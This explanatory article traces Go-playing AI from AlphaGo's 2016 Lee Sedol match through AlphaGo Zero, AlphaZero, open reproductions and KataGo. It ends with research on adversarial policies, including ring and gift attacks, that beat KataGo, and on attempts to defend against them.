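Lee and AlphaGo played five games in Seoul in March 2016, with two hours of thinking time per player in each game. AlphaGo won every game except the fourth.

The most famous move of the second game was move 37, when AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to limit the territory it can claim. Most professionals would not have considered it there, and commentators at first suspected a mistake. According to ITPro's *A definitive preview of the AI era*, written for the match's tenth anniversary in 2026, Lee took 15 minutes to reply and AlphaGo's move proved decisive. But An Younggil, a professional who analysed the game, called Lee's reply exquisite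 and thought that control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame.

AlphaGo began by imitating people, but it could choose such an unlikely move because its search could override the policy network when the positions that followed scored well. Those scores came from rollouts as well as the value network, so the move can't be credited to self-play alone.

In the fourth game, Lee took territory along the edges while AlphaGo built up influence in the centre and at the top, which Lee then invaded. Commentators thought he was losing until move 78, when he wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre. Gu Li, another leading professional, called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it. AlphaGo replied badly at move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and its estimate did not collapse until move 87. It then played a series of poor moves and eventually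 resigned.

AlphaGo's objective may help to explain those last moves. It aimed to win by any margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1.5 points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. When such a program is far behind, it gains nothing from solid moves that only reduce the margin of defeat, so it may try moves that work only if the opponent blunders. When it is far ahead, it gives away points it doesn't need, and commentators had noticed slack-looking moves of this kind in the second game.

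### What move 78 exposed

Self-play may have left AlphaGo with little knowledge of the positions that followed Lee's wedge. If neither side in the training games tended to find a move like Lee's, the value network would have seen few examples of what happened next. It could then misjudge such positions for a long time, because its usual opponent never exploited the error. Tesauro had warned of much the same danger in games without dice.

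David Ormerod, a Go commentator, instead blamed the search, which can miss a line of play that depends on an unlikely-looking move. The two explanations are compatible, since a move to which the policy network gives a low probability is both rare in its training games and a low priority in its search. One game isn't enough to distinguish between them.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later gave an account that fits the first explanation somewhat better. In remarks that TechYes carried after the Ke Jie match, he called the problem a "knowledge gap". The team had tried either to teach AlphaGo to handle such positions or to have it learn by itself. Hassabis did not blame the gap on self-play, so that link remains an inference from how DeepMind had trained the program. He said the team was confident of an improvement but could not be sure until AlphaGo faced a master like Ke, which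 suggests that self-play games alone could not show whether the repair had worked.

The fifth game may contain a smaller example. AlphaGo fell behind early after what Hassabis called a bad mistake. Michael Redmond, a professional who commentated on the match, speculated that it had missed the tombstone squeeze, a sequence people learn as a single pattern. A program that doesn't recognise the pattern has to work it out move by move. AlphaGo recovered and won, so an error of this kind doesn't always show up in the result.

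### Sixty online games and Ke Jie

Around New Year 2017, an updated AlphaGo played anonymously on two Go servers, under the names Magister and then Master. It won all 60 games against professionals, including three against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Fortune (2017) described the games as unofficial and noted that the purpose of some of AlphaGo's moves became clear only many turns later.

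A player who wins 95% of games has about a 5% chance of winning 60 in a row, since 0.95^60 is 0.046. The streak suggests a true win rate above roughly 95%, or a lead of more than 500 Elo points over this group of opponents, at least in fast games. Nearly all the games used overtime periods of 20 or 30 seconds, which left the professionals little time to think.

The streak is weaker evidence that Master had no exploitable flaw. Park Junghwan played it five times, and nobody else played it more than four times. A player who suspects a flaw needs repeated games to find it and learn how to steer a game toward it. An adversary trained against a fixed copy of a program gets many more attempts, and researchers later used this method on KataGo.

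Ke Jie lost a formal three-game match to AlphaGo 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. He lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and resigned the other two. About an hour into the second game, Hassabis reported that Ke was playing perfectly according to AlphaGo's evaluation. In the American Go Association's *Ke Jie* (2017), Ke said AlphaGo had still seemed "quite humanlike" the year before but was now "like a god of Go".

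Andy Okun, reporting from Wuzhen, wrote that this version had trained both of its networks on self-play games by earlier versions. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said there that AlphaGo had become so strong that its own games were the best data available. The new version ran on a single machine and used a tenth of the computation of the version that had played Lee, so its gain in strength didn't come from faster hardware during play. According to Scientific American, the earlier version ran on 48 tensor processing units, chips that Google designed for neural networks.

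TechYes took the 3–0 result as a sign that DeepMind had closed the knowledge gaps, and thought Ke might well have beaten the 2016 version. The first claim is hard to judge from three games, because Ke might never have reached the kind of position that had troubled AlphaGo against Lee. The second is speculation, though not unreasonable, since Lee had won a game and Ke was the stronger player.

### How much is a three-stone gain worth?

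At the Wuzhen summit, Silver also described the handicaps that DeepMind had measured between versions. According to Okun, the version that beat Fan could give four stones to the best earlier programs, the version that beat Lee could give three to the Fan version, and Master could give three to the Lee version. Silver cautioned that these handicaps did not necessarily convert into handicaps against people, so it did not follow that Master could give three stones to a professional as strong as the 2016 AlphaGo. Notes on the talk quoted in a forum thread, *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, give a stronger version of the warning, that margins between programs do not predict strength against humans.

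Professionals at the summit suggested that the reason was AlphaGo's slack play when ahead. If the Lee version starts with three extra stones, its predicted chance of winning is high from the first move, so it can give up points without lowering that chance by much. But it learned to judge positions from games between players of about its own strength, and a lead that looks safe may not be safe against Master. A professional with the same three stones would have good reason to protect the whole lead. If they did, Master would need to be much stronger to beat them than to beat the Lee version.

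A contributor to another forum thread, *Is AlphaGo already four stones stronger?*, suggested a second possible reason while discussing a rumoured four-stone gain by a newer version. The newer version might be exploiting the weakness that Lee had found, in game after game. That would produce a large handicap between the two programs but a much smaller gain against professionals without the weakness. The contributor offered this as speculation and thought it equally possible that the newer program was simply much stronger.

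The 2015 tournament gives some support to Silver's caution. Adding the value network was worth about 510 points in games between versions of AlphaGo, but only about 190 against Crazy Stone and Zen when they received handicap stones. The value of the stones also varied by player. Four stones raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, Zen's by 525 and Pachi's by 458. Both comparisons involve only programs, so neither provides a conversion rate for people. AlphaGo played its matches against Fan, Lee and Ke, and its 60 games as Master, without handicap stones, so they don't show how many stones it could have given a professional.

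## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, trained only by self-play

AlphaGo and Master, a later version that won 60 online games against professionals, both learned from human games before playing themselves. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and never trained on a human game. It beat both Master and the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by nearly the same method.

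### The loop that replaced human games

AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs, a probability for each move and a prediction of the result, so it does the work of both a policy network and a value network. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays games against itself. Before every move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations, using the network to suggest moves and to score positions. There are no rollouts.
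2. It stores each position along with the share of visits that the search gave to each move. When the game ends, it adds the winner.
3. Training moves the network's probabilities toward the visit shares and its prediction toward the actual result.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which makes them stronger too.

The search usually finds better moves than the network's first choice because it examines the moves that could follow. Training then teaches the network to reach roughly the same result in one quick calculation instead of 1,600 simulations. The next search starts from the network's improved suggestions and can improve on them again.

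The same network played both sides, with no pool of opponents. Earlier versions of the network still had some influence, because training drew positions at random from the latest 500,000 games, which spanned 20 rounds of 25,000 games each.

To avoid the narrow range of positions that Tesauro had warned about, Silver and colleagues added randomness in two places. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program chose moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them, instead of always playing the most visited. It also mixed the network's move probabilities for the current position with random noise, in a ratio of three to one, so the search might try any move.

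### The loss, term by term

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For one position it is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

In the first term, z is the result for the player to move, +1 or −1, and v is the network's prediction. If v is 0.2, meaning a 60% chance of winning, the term is 0.64 after a win and 1.44 after a loss. In the second term, p(a) is the network's probability for move a and π(a) is the target from the search. This term is smallest when the two match for every move. The third term is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights θ, multiplied by c, which was 0.0001. It keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

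Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search divides its 1,600 visits among them as follows.

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Target | Target minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 400 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.625 | +0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 200 | 0.125 | −0.075 |

The network gave A a higher probability than B, but most of the search's visits went to B because the positions after B scored better. With a constant of 1.5 in the search's selection rule, B's average value would only have to be about 0.06 higher than A's to produce these visit counts, a difference of 3 percentage points in winning chance.

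The network computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. The second term of the loss changes each raw score in proportion to the last column, raising B's score and lowering those of A and C. In this position the term is 1.127 before training and would fall to 0.900 if the network matched the target exactly. It can't reach zero because the target spreads probability over three moves.

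AlphaGo's self-play network learned only from the result of each game, so its update would tend to make B less likely if the player in this example went on to lose. AlphaGo Zero's policy target comes from comparing moves in the same position, so its update makes B more likely whatever the result, which affects only the prediction v.

The search depends on the network's predictions, which are still trained on only one result per game. If they are wrong about some kind of position, the search can recommend bad moves there, and the network will learn to copy them. Dwarkesh Patel's description of the search as suggesting "a strictly better action every single move" is therefore a little too strong.

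### Expert iteration in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same idea in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it expert iteration. The expert is a slow tree search, and the apprentice is a fast network that learns to imitate it. The apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger. They tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board.

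Their experiments measured each half of the loop separately. They first trained a network on about 400,000 positions, each with the visit shares from an ordinary search of 10,000 simulations. Without searching, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. A search guided by the network won 97% of games against the original search. Doubling the original search's simulations raised its win rate to only 56%.

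They also compared training on visit shares with training on the single move the search chose. The two networks predicted the search's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.7% for visit shares and 47.0% for the chosen move, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so training can focus on decisions where the choice matters.

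Anthony and colleagues then compared expert iteration with the kind of training used for AlphaGo's self-play network, starting both from the same network. Expert iteration learned faster, reached a higher level and varied little across five runs. They suggested that the network is kept from overfitting to its current opponent because the search considers several replies to each move. Their final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 simulations. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009.

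Anthony and colleagues published the first version of their paper after DeepMind had submitted its AlphaGo Zero paper but before DeepMind's was published. They estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their own system.

### Two training runs

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and generated 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, its rating passed that of the version that beat Lee. At the end of the run, the two programs played 100 games under the conditions of the Lee match, with AlphaGo Zero running on four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the older version on 48. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games, which implies a true win rate of at least about 96%, or a lead of at least 570 Elo points.

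The second run used a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and generated 29 million games. The resulting program beat Master 89–11. In a separate tournament at 5 seconds per move, it was rated 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master and 3,739 for the Lee version. Its lead over Master corresponds to an expected score of 87%, close to the 89% it scored in their match. The network alone, without search, was rated 3,055, so search still added more than 2,100 points even after 40 days of training the network to imitate the search.

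Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the rating calculation because ratings based only on self-play would have been unrealistically high. But earlier versions of AlphaGo played those matches, and the paper reports no games between AlphaGo Zero and a person.

Better network design also accounts for much of the improvement. In a separate experiment, Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same two million AlphaGo Zero games. Switching to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, raised the rating by more than 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The Lee version had neither improvement, so the 100–0 result reflects both the better design and the new training loop.

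During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered many corner sequences that professionals use and later dropped some of them in favour of its own variations. It learned ladders late, although people learn them as beginners. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group while the other keeps extending it, sometimes across the whole board. Each step is simple, but a stone on the far side of the board can decide the outcome, so a player has to look many moves ahead.

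### A network trained on human moves

To measure the value of human data, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to imitate the KGS games and gave it the same kind of search. This network was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

The imitation network remained better at predicting human moves. On a set of professional games, it ranked the professional's move first 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the network from AlphaGo Zero's first run. The self-play network was better at predicting who would win those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (One sentence in the manuscript reverses the result about winners, but these figures are from its table.) Playing well depends more on judging who is ahead than on predicting what people do.

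The comparison shows that self-play with search can do better than imitating a fixed collection of mostly amateur games, but not that starting from human games is harmful. Master is a closer test of that, since it used the same training algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but began with human data. However, it also used handcrafted input features and rollouts, so its loss to AlphaGo Zero could have several causes.

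AlphaGo Zero also had some built-in knowledge, including the rules of Go and a network design suited to a grid. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, so Silver and colleagues got eight training examples from each position. They replaced AlphaGo's 48 input grids with 17, which recorded only the stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it was.

### The test for new networks

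After every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero's latest network played 400 games against the best network so far. If the new network won more than 55% of them, it took over generating the training games. Otherwise the old network kept generating them while the new one continued to train. Silver and colleagues used this test to get the best possible training data, and they set the threshold above 50% so that a network would rarely pass by luck alone.

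The threshold is two standard errors above an even score, so a network of equal strength would pass about 2% of the time. But a 55% win rate corresponds to a gain of 35 Elo points, so the test would usually reject smaller improvements. A network that truly wins 52% of games would pass about one time in ten. The first run had 700,000 training steps, which means about 700 tests and 280,000 test games. That is nearly 6% of the number of games it generated for training.

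AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest network to generate games. Its paper gives no explicit reason, but other groups' results suggest that the test wasn't essential. Anthony and colleagues hadn't needed one in Hex and thought it would have taken too much computation. In *ELF OpenGo*, which describes a Facebook team's open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out that dropping the test greatly simplifies the system, because each new network can be used to generate games immediately.

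### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess, shogi and Go. They used the same settings for each game, except for the amount of noise added to encourage exploration, which they adjusted to the typical number of legal moves. AlphaGo Zero had predicted the chance of winning, but AlphaZero predicted the average result because chess and shogi games can be drawn. It also didn't use rotated or reflected board positions, as AlphaGo Zero had, because chess pawns move in only one direction.

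| Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Games generated in training | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 (chess) | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million | 12 hours |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day version (Go) | 60 | – | 40 | 21 million | 34 hours |

Stockfish had won the 2016 computer chess championship, and Elmo the 2017 computer shogi championship. AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's after four hours of training, but 5,000 TPUs were generating games during that time. That is a total of 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip.

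AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Stockfish, like most strong chess programs at the time, used minimax search with a handwritten formula for scoring positions. AlphaZero's neural network took much longer to score a position, but its scores let the program concentrate on a few promising lines.

Silver and colleagues also suggest why Monte Carlo tree search suits a neural network. The network's score for a position is sometimes badly wrong. With minimax, one large error can be passed back to the current position and determine the move. Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Earlier programs that combined minimax with neural networks could not compete with those using faster handwritten formulas.

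### The dispute over Stockfish

In the chess match, each program had one minute per move. Stockfish ran 64 threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, told Chess.com in December 2017 that the result by itself was fairly meaningless because of these settings. The developers had put much work into making Stockfish spend longer on critical moves, which a fixed time per move prevented. He also considered the memory far too small for so many threads and noted that the version of Stockfish was a year old.

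DeepMind answered with a longer match and published the results in *Science* in December 2018. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with 32 gigabytes of memory and could look up endgame positions in precalculated tables. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one that used an opening book.

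If a draw counts as half a win, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57% in the second, equivalent to leads of about 100 and 50 Elo points. The critics may have been right that the first match exaggerated the lead, although too much changed between the matches to say by how much. But AlphaZero won 155 of the 161 decisive games in the second match, so it was clearly the stronger player under those conditions.

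In the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues also partly tested whether AlphaZero could play well only from positions it had chosen. They had it play a 100-game match against Stockfish from each of the 12 most popular human openings, and it won every match. However, AlphaZero had often played all 12 openings in training, so none of the starting positions was unfamiliar.

### Rebuilding the programs

DeepMind did not release its code or trained networks, so other groups rebuilt the method from the papers. One rebuild, Facebook AI's ELF OpenGo, generated about 20 million games on 2,000 GPUs. It reached superhuman strength after nine days and finished training after 16, using 768,000 GPU-hours. Facebook AI (2019) acknowledged that most researchers would not be able to reproduce this training run even with the code.

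ELF OpenGo also played against people, a test that the AlphaGo Zero paper lacked. An early version won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. It had 50 seconds per move, while the professionals had no time limit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that a 20–0 record shows, at 95% confidence, only that the win rate against such players is at least about 83%. The team had changed the code during that version's training, so nobody can reproduce it exactly. The final version's strength against people is inferred from games in which it was about 150 Elo points stronger than the early one.

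The rebuild revealed problems that DeepMind's papers had not emphasised. AlphaGo Zero's ratings had risen smoothly, which Silver and colleagues took as a sign that it had avoided the cycles and forgetting reported by earlier researchers. Tian and colleagues found that the strength of their networks varied considerably during training. The ratings rose fairly steadily when they rated each network only against the one before it, but fell between training steps 300,000 and 400,000 when they used games among all the saved networks. Comparing only successive versions had hidden this decline, just as it would hide the rock-paper-scissors cycle.

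Early in training, Tian and colleagues' network also overestimated White's chances. Black therefore resigned games it might have won, leaving fewer examples that could have corrected the mistake. They dealt with this by training on equal numbers of Black and White wins. AlphaGo Zero used a different safeguard, playing 10% of its games to the end to check how often a player that would otherwise have resigned went on to win.

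ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders. Tian and colleagues attribute sudden drops in its predicted result during some games against the professionals to weaknesses such as this one. The professionals gained an advantage in those games but couldn't hold it. They also found that doubling the number of simulations still made the final program about 200 Elo points stronger, so the network had not learned everything that search could find.

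Volunteers trained Leela Zero by donating time on their own GPUs, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes. Tian and colleagues credit it with superhuman skill, though an early version of their program, ELF OpenGo, beat an April 2018 version of Leela Zero by 980 games to 18. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Leela Zero sometimes trained on data from ELF OpenGo's networks, which probably sped up its learning, so it wasn't a completely independent replication. The same paper introduced KataGo, an open-source program that learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo by the paper's own measure.

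By 2026, one person could attempt to rebuild such a system. Jang, a former Google robotics researcher, reports in *AutoGo* that his best network won 77% of its games against a recent KataGo release. He had the AI model Claude run many of the experiments. He told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that work that once took a research team and millions of dollars now cost a few thousand dollars in rented computing.

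Jang reported the 77% figure himself, without giving the number of games or each side's thinking time. He published code for training from self-play alone but doesn't say whether the winning network was trained that way. The project is therefore stronger evidence that the method has become cheap and accessible than that a small budget can now produce a program better than KataGo.

### What the method needs

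The search needs the rules of the game to work out the position that would follow each move before playing it. AlphaGo Zero learned which moves were good, but the programmers supplied the rules for which moves were legal and when the game was over.

The game must also have a result that a computer can determine. Human Go players often stop early and agree on which stones are dead, but a program that starts from random play can't rely on such agreement. Silver and colleagues therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives every final position a definite score.

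Simulation also has to be fast. With about 200 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, the 4.9 million games of the first run required roughly 1.6 trillion simulations. If each had been a real-world trial lasting one second, they would have taken about 50,000 years to run one after another.

Go, chess and shogi meet all of these conditions. They are also two-player zero-sum games in which both sides see the whole board, and Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to games of this kind. In a game with hidden cards or pieces, a player doesn't know the exact position, so this kind of search has no single position to start from.

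## KataGo and the opponents that beat it

AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo each needed thousands of chips to learn Go by self-play. In 2019 David Wu, a researcher at the trading firm Jane Street, released KataGo, an open-source program that became stronger than ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on at most 28 GPUs. Professionals and amateurs now use it to practise and analyse their games. Because anyone can run a copy, researchers could also train opponents against it. Those opponents beat KataGo in nearly every game, even though beginners could beat them.

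### What KataGo changed

KataGo plays itself, searches before each move and trains its network on the results, as AlphaZero did. Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* describes several changes that let the network learn more from each game.

One of KataGo's changes was to vary how long it searches. The network learns to predict results best from many quick games, because each game has only one result, but it learns move probabilities best from long searches, because a short search rarely departs from what the network already suggests. AlphaZero compromised by using the same number of simulations for every move. KataGo made a full search of 1,000 visits on a random quarter of its moves and a quick search of 200 on the rest (600 and 100 in the first two days), and trained only on the fully searched positions. This averages 400 visits per move, so the same computation produces about 2.5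 times as many games as full searches on every move would, with only about three eighths fewer fully searched positions.

A second change eases the credit assignment problem, which is that a loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point of the board, so an error about one corner produces a correction for that corner. It predicts the opponent's next move as well, which adds another training signal from every position.

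Wu also kept KataGo's network from learning to copy search visits made only for exploration. AlphaZero's network learned to copy even the visits caused only by random noise in its search. KataGo gives each move it tries at least √(2 × P × N) visits, where P is the move's probability after adding noise and N is the total number of visits. A move with a probability of 1% therefore gets at least four or five visits out of 1,000. Before training, KataGo subtracts these extra visits unless the move turned out to be good.

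Wu's other main changes were to the network. Its basic layers combine information from neighbouring points, so he added layers that compute averages and maximums over the whole board. He also gave the network some facts about Go as input, such as which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder.

Wu tested each change by leaving it out of a two-day training run. Without the ownership and score predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same rating, and without the whole-board layers about 1.6 times as long. Multiplying the factors for all six changes gives a speed-up of about 9, compared with the overall factor of 50 over ELF OpenGo. Wu thought the short runs understated the gains and attributed some of the remainder to engineering differences. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo at 1,600 visits per move.

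Volunteers later continued the training on their own computers. By mid-2022, training KataGo's strongest network had taken at least 15,900 GPU-days, about 30 times as many as the original run. Nearly all the training data still came from games the program played against itself.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

In 2019, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to beat simulated humanoid robots that had learned a two-player contest by self-play. The robots performed below human level, so perhaps such adversaries could beat only weak agents. Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

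They froze KataGo's network and had a new, randomly initialised network play against it. The adversary trained in much the same way as KataGo, with three differences:

1. It learned only from positions where it was its own turn. Training on KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.
2. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it drew a move from KataGo's network. An ordinary self-play search would have used the adversary's own network there, and so would have prepared for the wrong opponent.
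3. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it won more than half of its games. After reaching the strongest network, it faced that network with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The last step was needed because a random player loses almost every game to KataGo and so has few wins to learn from. The ownership and score predictions also helped, since even a lost game shows which parts of the board a player kept.

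The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used for KataGo. It took one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board. KataGo's network treated the scattered stones as dead and passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules, KataGo got no territory in areas that still contained enemy stones. When it passed, KataGo typically predicted that it would win by about 135 points, but it lost by about 86 once the adversary passed.

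This looks like a win on a technicality because human players would have removed the dead stones, but Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these scoring rules and that they had switched off its options for human-style scoring. KataGo won about 85% of games against the attack when it searched just 8 visits per move, and a hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

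### The ring

With that rule in place, Wang and colleagues repeated the training and got a different adversary, which wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. The diagram illustrates the idea on a 9 by 9 board, although the trained adversary won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger. X marks KataGo's stones, O marks the adversary's, and the dots and letters are empty points.

```
.  .  .  .  O  .  .  .  .
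.  .  O  O  a  O  O  .  .
.  O  X  X  X  X  X  O  .
.  O  X  O  O  O  X  O  .
.  O  X  O  c  O  X  O  .
.  O  X  O  O  O  X  O  .
.  O  X  X  X  X  X  O  .
.  .  O  O  b  O  O  .  .
.  .  .  .  O  .  .  .  .
```

The ring of 16 X stones touches two empty points, a and b. The adversary's group inside the ring touches only one, c. If the adversary plays at a, KataGo can save the ring by playing at c, which captures the eight stones inside and leaves plenty of room to live. If KataGo plays elsewhere, the adversary plays at b and captures all 16 stones.

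A real game takes much longer to reach this point. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo used 1,600 visits of search per move and estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. On move 20, the adversary began building a small group that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74, the adversary slowly encircled KataGo's surrounding stones. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved them with moves that a person with a few months' experience might find. In a typical loss, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

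Wu suggested that programs like KataGo have trouble judging groups of stones that form a ring, which are rare in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, switching the colour of one stone broke the ring, but the score changed by at most one point and the best moves stayed the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. The ring therefore seems to cause the error, rather than something else unusual in the adversary's play.

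The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, though with so few games the true rate at ten million could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The adversary used only 600 visits per move. If the players take each colour equally often, the 97.3% win rate means KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946 on a scale where the maximum is 1.

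### A circle of winners

The same adversary beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but it loses to people who barely know the game. One of its creators, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. It played more than 2,300 games on the KGS server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

Elo ratings can't represent a circle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and novices beat the adversary. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, which would make it the strongest Go player in the world, but its games against people put it near the bottom. Wang and colleagues use the circle to distinguish an exploit from an improvement. A strong Go player trained by a faster method would also beat KataGo, but it wouldn't lose to novices.

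Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that such circles become less common in games like Go as players get stronger. The KataGo result doesn't quite contradict this, because the circle includes weak players. But it shows that a weaker opponent can still beat a program that plays far above human level.

The attack also sometimes worked on programs the adversary had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits per move and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its opponent's, and even the best professionals almost never beat such programs.

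People transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won after giving the KGS bot nine handicap stones, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Other players used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the closed-source FineArt.

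### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether retraining or redesigning the network would remove the weakness. They judged each defence by training new adversaries against it, because a program can learn to beat a known attack and still lose to a new one. The table includes Wang and colleagues' earlier results for comparison. The last column gives the adversary's training computation as a share of the defender's.

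| Defender | Adversary | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, mid-2022, no defence | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, mid-2022, no defence | original ring attack | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, seeded positions | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, seeded positions | gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
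| KataGo, December 2023, seeded positions | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, seeded positions | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, seeded positions | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024, seeded positions | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | last adversary from the rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
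| KataGo after nine rounds | last adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | fresh ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | fresh ring attack | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer network | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. They later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues found that training the adversary further produced ring attacks that still worked, using rings of a different size and shape.

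Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that didn't use a ring. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could take one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits they estimate KataGo needed for superhuman play. It worked less well against longer searches. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the new attacks to its training. Three months later, a newly trained ring attack still won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

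Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of attack and defence, alternating between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each defence phase, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds.

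For a fair test, the researchers trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It used less than 5% of the defender's computation and won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The rounds therefore gave some protection against an attack that used little computation, as long as KataGo had time to search. The final adversary from the rounds, which had trained for much longer, still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

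The training that protected KataGo also made it weaker in ordinary games. The network from before the nine rounds won 66% of its games against the network from after them, with both at 4,096 visits. The attack phases used 18 times as much computation as the defence phases, which limited how many different attacks KataGo could learn from.

KataGo and most other Go programs use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had proposed that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large groups. In a transformer, each point can draw information directly from any other point, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

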